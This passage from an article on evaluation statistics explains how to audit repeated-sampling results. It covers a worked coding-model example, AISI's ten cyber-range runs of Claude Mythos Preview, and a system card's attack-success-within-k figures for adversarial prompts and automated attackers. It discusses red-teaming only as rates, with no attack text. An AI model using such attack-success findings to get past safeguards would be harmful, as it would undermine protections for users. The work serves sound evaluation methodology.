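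Safety testers can publish item-level results without publishing harmful text. Zhang and colleagues released one verdict per draw for most of their cells and withheld the responses. Readers can recompute coverage from these files but can't count distinct responses. Adding a hash of each response, a short code computed from its text, would let them count those too.

### A worked audit

Suppose a company tests a coding model on 50 problems in two arms, with 20 draws per problem in each arm. One arm uses a fixed template, and the other randomly rewords the problem for every draw. The company reports that the model solves 38% of the problems in 20 attempts with the template and 72% with rewording, and concludes that rewording almost doubles what the model can do.

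An auditor opens the log for the template arm, which stores a hash of each prompt and response.

| Item | Draw | Temperature | Seed | Prompt | Response | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 0 | 42 | a91f | 03c8 | Failed |
| 17 | 2 | 0 | 42 | a91f | 03c8 | Failed |
| 17 | 3 | 0 | 42 | a91f | 03c8 | Failed |
| 18 | 1 | 0 | 42 | 5d20 | 7be4 | Passed |

Every item in this arm has one distinct prompt, and 49 of the 50 have one distinct response, so the median distinct-response ratio is 1/20. Eighteen items passed on all 20 draws and 31 passed on none. The remaining item has two distinct responses, and the one that passed appears in three of the 20 draws. Serving noise probably caused the second response, since decoding was greedy and the prompt was fixed. The reworded arm also ran at temperature zero, but it sent 20 different prompts per item, so its draws were real attempts.

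The company can restate the template result immediately. Of the 1,000 draws, 18 × 20 + 3 = 363 passed, so one greedy attempt solves about 36% of the problems. The 95% margin is ±13 points, calculated from the 50 item averages. Treating the 1,000 draws as separate observations would have given ±3 points.

The claim about rewording needs a comparison over 20 attempts, so the company reruns both arms at temperature 1, with a new seed for every draw and the cache off. The template arm now has the following counts.

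| Successes in 20 draws | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 17 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

That is 294 successes in 1,000 draws, for a single-draw rate of 29.4%. Coverage at 20 is 33/50, or 66%, and the subset formula gives 58% at N = 10. The single-draw rate is lower than in the greedy run, but coverage at 20 is 28 points higher.

In the reworded arm, the model solves 37 problems at least once. Seven of these went unsolved with the template, and three problems were solved only with the template. The difference is 4 problems out of 50, or 8 points, with a margin of ±12 points. The company can now publish a correction:

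> Given 20 independent attempts per problem, the model solved 33 of 50 problems with the fixed template (66%, ±13 points) and 37 of 50 with reworded prompts (74%, ±12 points). The difference is too small for this test to show which is better. We sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 1, with a new seed for every draw and no response cache, and made all 20 draws on every problem. We graded the responses with unit tests. The template arm had 1 distinct prompt per problem and the reworded arm had 20. The median distinct-response ratio was 1.00 in both. We attach the number of successes on each problem. We withdraw our earlier figure of 38%, which came from copies of one greedy attempt per problem, and our claim that rewording almost doubles the number of problems solved.

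### Three completions in ten runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step task in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

If the runs were independent, the subset formula estimates the chance of at least one completion in two attempts as 1 − C(7, 2)/C(10, 2) = 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. With only ten runs, the exact 95% interval for the single-run rate is 0.07 to 0.65, which gives a range of 0.13 to 0.88 for two attempts. For eight attempts the formula gives 1, because only seven of the recorded runs failed, but at a true rate of 0.3, eight new runs would all fail about 6% of the time.

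The post answers some of a reader's questions about those ten runs.

| Question | What the April post reports |
|---|---|
| How many runs and completions? | 10 and 3 on one network, which is the complete item-level count |
| How long could each run last? | Up to 100 million tokens |
| Were all ten runs exact copies? | No, because some finished and others didn't |
| What were the temperature, seeds and cache settings? | Not stated |
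| Did every run start from a clean copy of the network? | Not stated |
| How did AISI verify that a step was complete? | Not stated |
| Did AISI fix the number of runs in advance? | Not stated, although two other models also had 10 |
| How uncertain is the 3 in 10? | No interval, only the lowest and highest number of steps at each token budget |

The different outcomes don't prove that the runs were independent. Serving noise could produce different results from even greedy runs of this length, and files from a completed run could help a later one. The order of the runs would be a useful clue. If the three completions were the last three runs, chance alone would produce that order only 1 time in 120.

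*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses data from the same network and describes the runs as five independent trajectories in a virtualised environment, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. This supports independence, but the description may not cover Mythos Preview, because the April post lists ten full-length runs for that model and five for several others. A virtual machine is easy to reset, but using one doesn't show that AISI reset it between runs.

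In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts. This raises the two-attempt estimate from 0.53 to 0.87, but the evidence for a real improvement on this network is weak. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, nine completions in twenty runs would be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The May post also reports 3 completions in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives AISI's earlier count as 2 in 10. The extra completion raises the two-attempt estimate from 0.38 to 0.53.

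Copying would have affected another result in the April post less. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, averaged over five runs. Copied runs would make this average less precise, but it would still estimate the single-attempt success rate.

### A system card with success within k attempts

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports the company's tests of the new model. One safety benchmark in the card has 28 scenarios and 1,130 adversarial prompts from a public competition. The card reports how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of attempts.

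| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if every one had the single-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The last column isn't in the card. It is calculated as 1 − (1 − p)^15, where p is the single-attempt rate. If the 15 attempts had been exact copies, the figures for 1 and 15 attempts would have been the same, so at least some of the attempts were different. The reported figures are lower than those in the last column, which is normal when some scenarios are harder than others, but partial overlap between attempts would also lower them. The benchmark's description says that Anthropic removed duplicate prompts, but not how it chose the 15 attempts, so readers can't tell the two explanations apart.

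The comparison between developers is also complicated because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would have made the other models look more robust, so they can't explain Opus 5's lower rates.

Other tests in the card report both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, which is better than reporting either figure alone. With thinking on and no safeguards, Opus 5 had almost the same single-attempt success rate in two environments, each with 200 attempts per scenario. In coding, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the successes fell in 13 of 40 scenarios. In computer use, 0.54% succeeded, but all the successes were in 1 of 14 scenarios. Coverage at 200 was therefore 33% in coding and 7% in computer use.

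For computer use, readers can work out how many successes each scenario had. A success rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is 15 successes, all of them in one scenario's 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the subset formula gives coverage at 10 of 55% for that scenario and about 4% over all 14. For coding, 45 successes could be split among 13 scenarios in many ways, so readers can't calculate coverage at 10 without the counts for each scenario.

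The card describes the attackers in these tests as refining their attacks through interaction with a model. For coding, Anthropic trained the attacker on earlier models and transferred it to the new ones. For computer use, Anthropic optimised the attacker directly on the test cases. If the attacker also learned during the 200 recorded attempts, their order matters and the 4% estimate is invalid. The count of scenarios with at least one success would still be a correct result for one search of 200 attempts.
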